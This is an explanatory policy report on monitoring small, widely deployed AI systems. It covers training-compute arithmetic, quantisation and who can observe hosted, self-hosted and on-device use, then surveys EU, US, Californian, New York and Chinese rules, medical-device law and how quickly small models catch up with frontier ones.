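# Monitoring Risk in Small, Cheap, Widely Deployed AI Systems

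## What are small, widely deployed AI systems, and who can observe them?

A small AI system is built on a model that took less computing power to train than the thresholds lawmakers use to identify the most advanced models. Small systems filter spam, transcribe speech, suggest replies to text messages and look for signs of disease in data from a wristwatch. Some run on a company's servers, others on a laptop or phone with no internet connection. Most safety oversight is aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Puri (2026) observes in *Small models, big threats* that most concrete AI policies so far have managed risk by looking at how much computing power a system takes to build or run. This approach leaves open what happens with smaller systems and how anyone would find out.

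### Parameters, training compute and fine-tuning

A model consists of a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and guesses the next token by multiplying and adding with its parameters. Training is the search for good parameter values. The computer guesses the next token in some existing text, compares the guess with the actual token, and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

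Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For most language models a rule of thumb comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the next token, and roughly four go into calculating how to adjust the parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Some laws and policies set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the developer has extra duties. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP, about fourteen times what this model needs.

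Developers use training compute once, when they build the model. The parameter count matters to whoever runs the model, because their machine has to store the parameters and compute with them for every token. Puri, who is concerned with what an attacker could run at home, therefore defines "low-compute" models by parameter count, with a limit of 30 billion. The two measures often agree on which models are small, but they can disagree.

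Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A software company might fine-tune a general model on its own support conversations so that it answers in the company's style. If those conversations come to 10 million tokens and the model has 8 billion parameters, the extra training takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in the original run. This adds almost nothing to the compute total, but it can change how the model behaves. The result is a derivative, a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compression or similar changes.

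### Why 8 billion parameters fit on a laptop

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with eight billion parameters takes 16 GB. A typical laptop with 16 GB of memory can't hold both the model and its operating system. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the same model takes 4 GB.

Quantisation reduces each parameter from 16 bits to 4 by storing it at lower precision. One simple 4-bit scheme divides the parameters into blocks of 32, stores one scale factor for each block, and replaces each parameter with a whole number between −8 and 7. If the scale factor is 0.01, a parameter of 0.0437 is stored as 4 and read back as 0.04. This rounding leaves small errors in the parameters, and the practical question is how much they matter when there are billions of them.

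Compressing a model to 4 bits can leave its test scores almost unchanged. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, compressed Meta's widely used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in thirteen ways and ran each version through five standard tests of mathematics, common sense, instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness. The 16-bit file was 16.1 GB, and its average score was 69.47. A popular 4-bit version was 4.9 GB and averaged 69.15. Its file was larger than the 4 GB that 4 bits per parameter would take, because the format also stores scale factors and keeps some parameters at higher precision. It generated text faster than the 16-bit version, at 5.1 tokens a second against 2.8 on the same processors, because the machine had less data to move. The most aggressive 3-bit version scored lower, averaging 65.49, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 77.6 to 68.3.

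That leaves a 16 GB laptop about 11 GB for everything else, including the working memory that grows as a conversation gets longer. None of Kurt's five tests measures whether a compressed model still refuses dangerous requests, so the reassuring average reflects only competence.

### Small, open and widespread are separate properties

Discussions of AI risk tend to conflate low training compute, open weights and wide deployment, though a model can have one of these properties without the others. A model has low training compute if its developer used little computation to train it. It has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, usually from a model hub (a site such as Hugging Face where people publish models), and then run and change them. It is widely deployed if many people and products use it.

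Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, released in 2024, was small and closed. Google offered it to software developers through its own interface at half the price of the ordinary 1.5 Flash (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B is now production ready*). Neowin's *Google democratizes AI with Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B* gives its size as 8 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, a model this size would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so it almost certainly fell far below the European line. It was a hosted model, meaning that customers used it through the provider's servers, where the provider could observe the use, and never received the model file.

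DeepSeek-V4-Pro is nearly the reverse. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, released it in April 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. DeepSeek also sells access to it as a hosted service, so some uses of the model can be observed while others can't. The model is too large to run on any laptop. The August version is an 893 GB download (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*), about 180 times the size of Kurt's 4-bit file.

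The model uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek reports that its initial training used more than 32 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by 49 billion by 32 trillion gives an estimated training compute of 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, just under 10²⁵. Either the tokens beyond 32 trillion or the later stages of training, which this estimate leaves out, could easily bring the true figure above 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁵ could therefore class one of the largest models that anyone can download as either small or large, depending on how the compute is counted.

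Small AI systems also include some that few people would think of as models. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an Apple Watch feature that warns wearers of possible high blood pressure. Apple (2025) describes the classifier behind it, a model that sorts its inputs into categories. The watch's optical sensor records the pulse for 60 seconds roughly every two hours. One model picks out features of the signal, a set of simpler models turns them into a risk score, and the software averages the scores over 30 days. If the average passes a fixed limit, the wearer gets a notification. Apple developed the system with data from just over 100,000 study participants, far less data than the text used to train a language model. The system's weights are closed. University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) puts the number of Apple Watch users at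 about 200 million worldwide, though only those with recent watches can receive the alerts.

### One request, three places

Who can see what people do with a model depends on where it runs. Suppose someone has written a text message impersonating a bank and asks an AI system to correct the English.

| Where the model runs | Who holds logs | Who can stop abuse | Who can issue a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
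| Provider's servers (hosted) | The provider by default, and often the deployer | The provider and the deployer | The provider, for all users at once |
| User's own computer (self-hosted) | The user, if anyone | The user | The developer can publish one; the user must install it |
| Phone or other device, offline | Often nobody | Only checks already on the device | The manufacturer, once the device connects |

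With a hosted model, the message travels over the internet to the provider, whose computers run the model and send back the corrected text. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days when outside software uses its models. These logs may include the prompt, the response and the outputs of automated classifiers. If the same account sends four hundred bank messages, OpenAI can notice and cut the account off. It can also change the model or add a filter on its own servers without users having to install anything.

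A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in a product or in their own work. Often the deployer is a company between the model's provider and the user. A company that builds a writing app on a hosted model, for example, may know who its customers are when the provider doesn't. Some deployers also take over monitoring from the provider. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its abuse logs if they take responsibility for their own users' behaviour.

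A provider that hosts a model therefore cannot always observe how it is used. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that under the strictest of these arrangements, the company's staff cannot review prompts or responses, and the older automated checks look at each interaction separately. Those checks can miss misuse that is visible only across a series of interactions, because correcting one bank message looks like ordinary proofreading. OpenAI's newer automated checks compare related interactions but return only a category and a severity, with the content withheld from staff. When these checks flag a problem, the customer has to work out what happened.

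A user can also send the same message to a model running on a laptop. Ollama is a program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's own machine. After the download, the request stays on the computer. The company behind Ollama says, "We don't see your prompts or data when you run locally." Any logs belong to the owner of the machine, who can delete them. If an employer runs the model for its staff, the employer is the owner and can monitor their use closely. The model itself may refuse the request if its developer trained it to, but the user can then try a different model, and there is no account to close.

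A developer can release a fix, but users decide whether to install it. Ollama's automatic updates on Mac and Windows replace the program, which is separate from the model files. Someone who downloaded a faulty model last year keeps it until they choose to replace it, as does anyone who built a derivative from it.

Recent Android phones contain a Google service called AICore, which runs a compact model, Gemini Nano, on the phone's own processor. Proofreading is one of its standard uses. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, such features work in airplane mode and the text never goes to Google. Google's *Gemini Nano*, written for app developers, adds that AICore keeps no record of the input or output once it has finished. So after correcting the scammer's message, AICore has no record of the request that anyone, including the phone's owner, could examine. Any safeguard has to work inside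 the phone while it handles the request. A mobile network or messaging service might still catch the message when the scammer sends it, but would have no reason to connect it with an AI model.

Google can still change the model. New versions arrive in the background when the phone is online, and the phone keeps the old one for up to three days in case the new one fails. This is close to the opposite of the self-hosted case, and better in one respect, because a repair can reach the phones without their owners doing anything. But AICore does not send Google a record of use, so Google has to learn from its own testing or from complaints that a repair is needed.

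### Watching one system and watching a population

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system's behavior and effects once it is in use. It can track a single system or a population of systems. A hospital that checks every month whether its transcription software still gets drug names right is monitoring a single system. Monitoring the population means finding out how many hospitals use that software, in which versions, and how many patients its mistakes have hurt, which takes information that no single hospital has. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government study, covers only the monitoring of single systems and leaves out questions such as how widely models spread.

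There is quite a good description of one such system, Apple's blood-pressure alert. Apple tested the classifier on 1,863 people with no diagnosis of high blood pressure, who also measured themselves with an ordinary cuff. It alerted 41.2 per cent of those who had high blood pressure (the sensitivity) and correctly sent no alert to 92.3 per cent of those who did not (the specificity). Apple had locked the algorithm before the test, so it does not keep learning from new data.

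The chance that an alert is correct depends on who is wearing the watch. The University of Utah researchers and their colleagues combined Apple's error rates with a national health survey. Among eligible adults under 30, about 14 per cent have high blood pressure without knowing it. In a group of 1,000, 58 of the 140 people with the condition would get an alert, but so would 66 of the 860 without it, so only 47 per cent of alerts would be correct. Among those aged 60 and over, 45 per cent have undiagnosed high blood pressure. In a group of 1,000, 185 would get a correct alert and 42 a false one, so 81 per cent of alerts would be correct. But 265 of the 450 older people with the condition would get no alert, and some of them may assume their blood pressure is normal.

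The watch is the same in both groups. An engineer who checked it every day would find it working as designed, but would still not know how many people it had wrongly alarmed or reassured. The researchers did not know either; they had modelled the effect and were planning further work to estimate the numbers.

Outsiders can sometimes get a partial view of self-hosted models by scanning the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable machines running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. Nearly half let the model use tools, for instance to run code. This is a limited form of population monitoring, but it revealed more than any of the models' developers could have learned from their own records. The sample is skewed because Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine unless the owner changes a setting.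 The scan therefore missed every ordinary laptop installation, and these may well be the majority. A count of machines also doesn't show what their owners do with them.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred. A count of incidents is of little use without the exposure, since ten incidents in a thousand uses would be alarming but ten in a billion might be very good. The provider of a hosted model can usually count requests, but possibly no one can count uses of a model file that strangers have copied or a feature that keeps no records.

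A regulator who wants to know how people use a hosted frontier model can at least ask the company that hosts it. For systems below the thresholds, a company may have logs, a laptop owner may have records in a folder, or the system may run on a phone that no longer stores the request. Does oversight focused on frontier models miss important harm from these other systems, and if so, what kind of monitoring could find it?

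## Which rules apply to AI systems below the compute thresholds?

The duties that compute thresholds place on frontier models don't apply to small systems, but some AI laws impose duties on particular uses, such as ranking job applicants or detecting disease, whatever the size of the model. Any legal obligation to monitor a small system has to come from these use-based laws or from older laws on medical devices, unsafe products and unfair business practices. The European Union has the broadest use-based duties, but the main ones will probably not apply until December 2027.

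### Where the thresholds stand in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and another for the systems that companies build on them. Two compute thresholds apply to the models. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, comes from the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act. A model above it normally counts as general-purpose if it can also produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties don't require the developer to find out what the model does after release.

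The higher threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft, and track and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). These rules have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them.

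The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is one of the few parts of the model rules that consider how widely a model is used, and it suits hosted models because their providers keep customer accounts. People who download an open-weight model don't have to register with its developer, so such a model could be on millions of laptops without having any registered business users.

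*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of initial training. The EU's total also includes fine-tuning, generating artificial training data and other work to improve the model before release. Counting this additional compute could put DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is just under 10²⁵ FLOP by the narrower count, above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek would then have to track serious incidents involving a model that anyone can download and run in private.

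California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ training operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Developers who train a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release it and tell the state about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was trained with roughly a tenth of the threshold compute.

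President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to Pistillo and colleagues. It required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Such a specialised model might be dangerous at a small fraction of a chatbot's compute. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, and neither the EU nor the two states have a separate biological threshold.

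Congress could still override the state laws. A House draft from June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft by Senate negotiators would also override state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state rules to outlast November's midterm elections, though they think a federal standard could follow.

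The effect of any pre-emption clause on small systems would depend on its exact wording. If Congress displaced only the frontier-model laws, nothing would change for small systems, but if it displaced state AI laws in general, it could remove some of the few American rules that apply to them.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third test

The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, is above the EU's lower threshold and far below the others. Its developer must therefore provide documentation in the EU, but no compute-based law requires the developer to monitor the model for harm.

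Now suppose a company downloads this model and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of its own data. At six operations per parameter for each token, the extra training takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. Here that threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 50,000 times what the company used. To reach it, the company would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens, and few organisations have that much data. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold for a model of this class is instead one third of 10²³ FLOP, which is still about 7,000 times what the company used. Even a modifier that exceeded the threshold would have to provide documentation only for the modification.

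SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have set a different rule. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a distinct covered model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, regardless of how much compute the original took. The company in the example used about one six-millionth of that threshold.

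Both tests measure the resources used to modify a model, which are a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Quantisation and merging barely count under either test because they involve little or no further training. There may be good reasons to spare hobbyists the paperwork required of large developers, but under these tests no one is responsible for most derivatives as models, and the law applies to them only when someone puts them to a regulated use.

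The guidelines are stricter about small models that a developer makes from its own large ones. Under the interpretation in Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller, more efficient variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from did. The developer of a compact model for phones may therefore have to provide the documentation even if that model's own training run used little compute.

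### High-risk uses under the AI Act

A system can become high-risk under the AI Act by two routes. *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament's implementation timeline, calls the first route product safety. It covers systems that are themselves regulated products, such as medical devices, or that serve as safety components of such products. The second route covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include ranking job applicants, marking exams, scoring credit and deciding who gets public benefits. A tool that ranks CVs is normally high-risk even if it runs on an 8-billion-parameter model on a recruiter's laptop, while a far larger model that suggests recipes is not.

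A company can take on these duties without having trained anything. The Act calls whoever puts a system on the market under their own name its "provider", so a company that turns a general chatbot into a CV-ranking tool and sells it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original chatbot's provider must then share documents and known limitations with the company and give it technical access, unless it clearly stated in advance that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system.

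Two of the provider's duties cover the period after release. One, under the European Commission's *Article 72*, is to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The data can come from deployers or other sources. The provider of a CV-ranking tool might check whether the tool's rankings shift as the labour market changes, or whether it marks down applicants from particular schools. This duty applies at any model size. However, each provider monitors its own system, and nobody has to combine the results across the many tools that may share one underlying model.

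The second duty is to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the maximum delay as 15 days in general, ten days after a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The authority then has seven days to act.

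The reporting deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the CV tool systematically rejects applicants over 50. This could well breach equality law and so count as a serious incident. But the employer sees a shortlist of suitable candidates, the rejected applicants see a rejection email, and the provider may see nothing if the software runs on the employer's machines. The reporting duty therefore adds little unless the required monitoring has first revealed an incident. Small errors and near misses do not count as serious incidents, however many people they affect, unless they also breach someone's rights.

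### The postponement, and the systems it may exempt for good

The high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

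The postponement covers the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set their technical requirements. It does not cover the monitoring and reporting rules in Articles 72 and 73, which are in a later chapter. The amendment kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026), so these articles formally already apply. But they concern only high-risk systems, and until December 2027 no rule in force determines which systems those are.

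The supporting guidance is also incomplete. In its *AI Act* (2025) consultation, the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for serious incidents in September 2025, some weeks after the final version was legally due. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a single binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need it.

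A transitional rule could matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type and model. A company that sells its first CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could go on selling identical copies for years without monitoring any of them. The tools most widely used by late 2027 are therefore the most likely to be exempt. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private employers, banks and insurers have no such deadline.

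Companies rarely leave software unchanged, and replacing the model inside a product would probably count as a significant change. Products that companies update often may therefore lose the exemption quickly. The exemption could also give some companies a reason to keep an old model.

The Omnibus also narrows the product route. Software used only for convenience, user assistance or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery moves out of the main regime, and its own safety rules must adopt equivalent requirements, including monitoring and incident reporting, by August 2028.

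### A ban that covers small image models

Since 2 December 2026, as scheduled, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to some of the smallest generative systems in circulation. It covers any system whose provider intends it to make such material. It also covers systems where such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, if the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards.

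The safeguards have to suit the way the provider distributes the system. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, suggest that a provider who keeps control of the system through a website could follow up reports of misuse. For open-source releases, under the recitals, the distribution strategy affects which corrections are reasonable. This is sensible because nobody can recall a file from strangers' computers, but it means that fewer corrections may be possible when the original developer is least able to see how the system is used.

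The ban on use applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately. If a man makes such images of a neighbour on his own laptop, his conduct falls under his country's criminal law. The Act can apply to the company that supplied his app, but it has no mechanism for counting how often people make such images privately.

Providers of systems of any size that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial in a way machines can detect. For systems already on the market, that duty began on the same day in December.

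### What open-source developers are spared

The Act covers providers who place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based (see the version with amendments marked by Osborne Clarke, 2026), but it exempts open-source developers from some duties. It does not apply to a free and open-source AI system unless the system is high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The developer of an open-source general-purpose model does not have to write the technical documentation or inform the companies that build on the model, as long as it poses no systemic risk. The developer must still have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

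A provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with whoever supplies its models and components, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even when the model is free. Read literally, this rule requires a company that builds a credit-scoring tool on a model from a public hub to sign an agreement with the model's developer. It is hard to see how that would work for a model that an anonymous user merged from three others. The Omnibus adds breaches of this duty to the offences that can lead to a fine.

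The EU's AI Office supervises an AI system when the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions for regulated products and some public uses. It would probably supervise Google's proofreading feature on Android phones, for example. The Office can demand information, inspect premises and order a company to keep data. A national authority supervises a start-up's product built on a downloaded model, so the products built on one popular model could be supervised by authorities in 27 countries.

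### Medical devices, unsafe products and unfair practices

Medical-device law regulated small AI systems long before anyone proposed a compute threshold. In the United States, a manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. European medical-device law sets deadlines of 15, ten or two days depending on severity, much like those in the AI Act. To avoid double reporting, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports on AI systems that are medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights.

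These duties cover Apple's blood-pressure alert, but device reporting works best when something visibly breaks. The alert's main weakness is that the watch misses more than half of cases even when it works as designed, so a missed case isn't obviously a malfunction. If someone it failed to alert later had a stroke, the family might have no reason to think of the watch.

General product law works similarly. American manufacturers, importers and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information suggesting that a consumer product has a hazardous defect. A talking toy would count as a consumer product, but it is less clear whether an app would. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective system can claim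 compensation without proving negligence, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. However, there will be no log to disclose if the system, such as a phone feature, keeps no record of its inputs. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Consumer law can penalise a company for failing to monitor an AI system. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The commission alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers as a result. It also alleged that Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false matches. The settlement barred the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The case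 did not depend on training compute, and it was brought against a deployer that had bought the system from others. But Rite Aid had used the system for about eight years by the time it stopped, so this kind of law is not a substitute for monitoring.

California has gone further for companion chatbots. Since January 2026, SB 243 has applied to chatbots that simulate a social relationship, whatever model they run on. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. These reports will give the state a count of referrals across all the chatbots the law covers, whereas the EU's duties apply to single providers and produce no such total. But without data on how much people use these chatbots, nobody could tell whether a rise in referrals meant more distress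 or more users.

### China's filing rules

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures contain no compute threshold, so a chatbot built on a small model can need the same approval as one built on a frontier model. A company that only connects its app to a model someone else has already filed usually goes through a lighter registration with the local authority.

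A national standard describes what assessors should look for, much of it political content. The standard includes a test bank of at least 2,000 questions and a minimum share of acceptable answers. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

China's filing requirement gives officials a register of public generative AI services, including small ones, which their Western counterparts lack. However, the measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a factory's internal assistant needs no filing. The register also doesn't record what people do with a Chinese open-weight model after downloading it in Brazil or Germany. Each filing describes a system at the time of approval, which makes it closer to a licence than to monitoring.

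### Is training compute the right place to draw a line?

One argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts and an auditor can check it afterwards, whereas dangerous capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. Pistillo and colleagues add that training a leading model costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. They describe the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and accept that it misses some risks. Heim and Koessler (2024) take much the same position in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and argue that compute alone should not determine which precautions a developer has to take.

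If a threshold is only a filter for choosing which models to test, falling below it is not evidence that a model is safe. Filtering is still a reasonable way to use a small number of expert evaluators.

Critics reply that the filter is becoming less accurate. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that improvements in language model algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, 30 months ago. At that rate, about 10²⁴ FLOP would now achieve the performance that required 10²⁵ then. By June 2027 the figure would be about 6 × 10²³, slightly less than the training compute of the 8-billion-parameter model in the example. The calculation is rough, because a small model may not be able to benefit from every improvement, but it suggests that a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly.

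Defenders of compute thresholds make two arguments. The first is that the Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. The second is that new dangers should still appear first in the largest models, which gives everyone else some warning before the same abilities spread. The second argument seems right, but the warning is useful only if someone then monitors smaller models for those abilities, and the threshold doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

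One argument for compute thresholds is that larger models sometimes acquire abilities abruptly, but this may also happen below the thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of arithmetic, which early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the lowest threshold now in force. Some researchers think such jumps are partly an effect of scoring answers as either right or wrong. Pistillo and colleagues respond that for many tasks, what matters is whether the answer is right. Whichever view is correct, an abrupt gain at that scale would have gone unnoticed under every current threshold.

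Hooker (2024) objects more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. One of her examples is that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model less than a year older. She would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk. The counterargument is that a changing composite index is harder to predict and easier to dispute, and developers want to know before training which rules will apply. That is a fair point about large developers planning large training runs, but it does not help with models that would fall below the compute threshold anyway.

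Much of what a system can do also comes from outside the original training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys techniques such as better prompting, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers. Most of them improved results on particular tests as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Twenty times 7.2 × 10²³ is above 10²⁵, but the gains are limited to certain tasks and do not make a small model equal to a large one overall. Larger models can use the same techniques, so they may largely keep their lead, but models below a fixed compute threshold still become more capable.

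Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the largest developers as companies, for instance those that spend above a certain amount on AI research. This could cover some small systems that compute thresholds miss, because a rule for Google as a company could extend to the compact model in its phones. It would not cover a hobbyist's derivative model or a start-up's CV tool. California's law already combines the two approaches by adding a revenue test to its compute threshold, which makes the law narrower.

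None of these measures depends on how much a system is used. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 8-billion-parameter model would have to process 45 trillion tokens before its running compute equalled its training compute. With 100 million users at 1,500 tokens a day each, that would take 300 days. Its training compute would be the same if it had no users. The watch classifier would stay below almost any threshold a legislature could plausibly choose. For other systems, lowering the thresholds would require more developers to write documents and perhaps catch more dangerous capabilities, but it would not show how often a widely used system goes wrong.

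For small systems, the rules that depend on use matter more. The table shows how they apply to several examples. It leaves out general liability and consumer law, which could apply to any commercial product in the table, and China's filing rules, which depend on whether a company offers the system to the public in China.

| System | EU rules for general-purpose models | California and New York frontier laws | Duty to monitor use or report harm |
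|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model above 10²⁶ FLOP | All, including systemic-risk duties | California now; New York from January 2027 | Yes, for serious incidents |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Copyright policy and data summary; all duties if above 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Only if above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Open-source model, 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Copyright policy and data summary | No | None |
| Derivative of it, fine-tuned on 100 million tokens | None for the modifier | No | None |
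| The same derivative, sold to rank job applicants | None for the modifier | No | EU high-risk duties from December 2027, unless already on sale |
| Gemini Nano, proofreading on a phone | Probably documentation, copyright policy and data summary | Unlikely | None for this use |
| Apple Watch blood-pressure alert | None | No | Medical-device reporting now; AI Act duties only after a significant redesign |
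| Companion chatbot on a small model | Depends on the model | No | California: yearly count of crisis referrals from July 2027 |
| App that makes fake nude images of real people | Depends on the model | No | None; the EU has banned it since December 2026 |

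## How soon do small models match earlier frontier models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that in August 2025 anyone with a top gaming graphics card could run a model about as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. Defenders of compute thresholds count on this lag for early warning of new dangers. The value of that warning depends on how long the lag is and whether a given danger appears first in frontier models.

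### Why capability moves into smaller models

Developers can make up for a small number of parameters by training on more data. In open-weight models, training tokens per parameter have grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Recent models have been trained on about 20 times as many tokens per parameter as a well-known 2022 analysis found best for a fixed training budget. Developers exceed that ratio because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

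Another method is distillation, training a small model on a large one's outputs. The small model learns from worked solutions instead of picking up the same skill from ordinary text. Epoch AI lists scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with about 32 billion parameters, scored 47 per cent in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek published a model of the same family and size, trained on outputs of its much larger R1, that scored 62 per cent. By May 2025 a distilled model with 8 billion parameters had reached 61 per cent, while Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size had scored 26 per cent. Distillation partly explains why small models follow the frontier, since it needs a large model to copy from, and why they can follow it closely.

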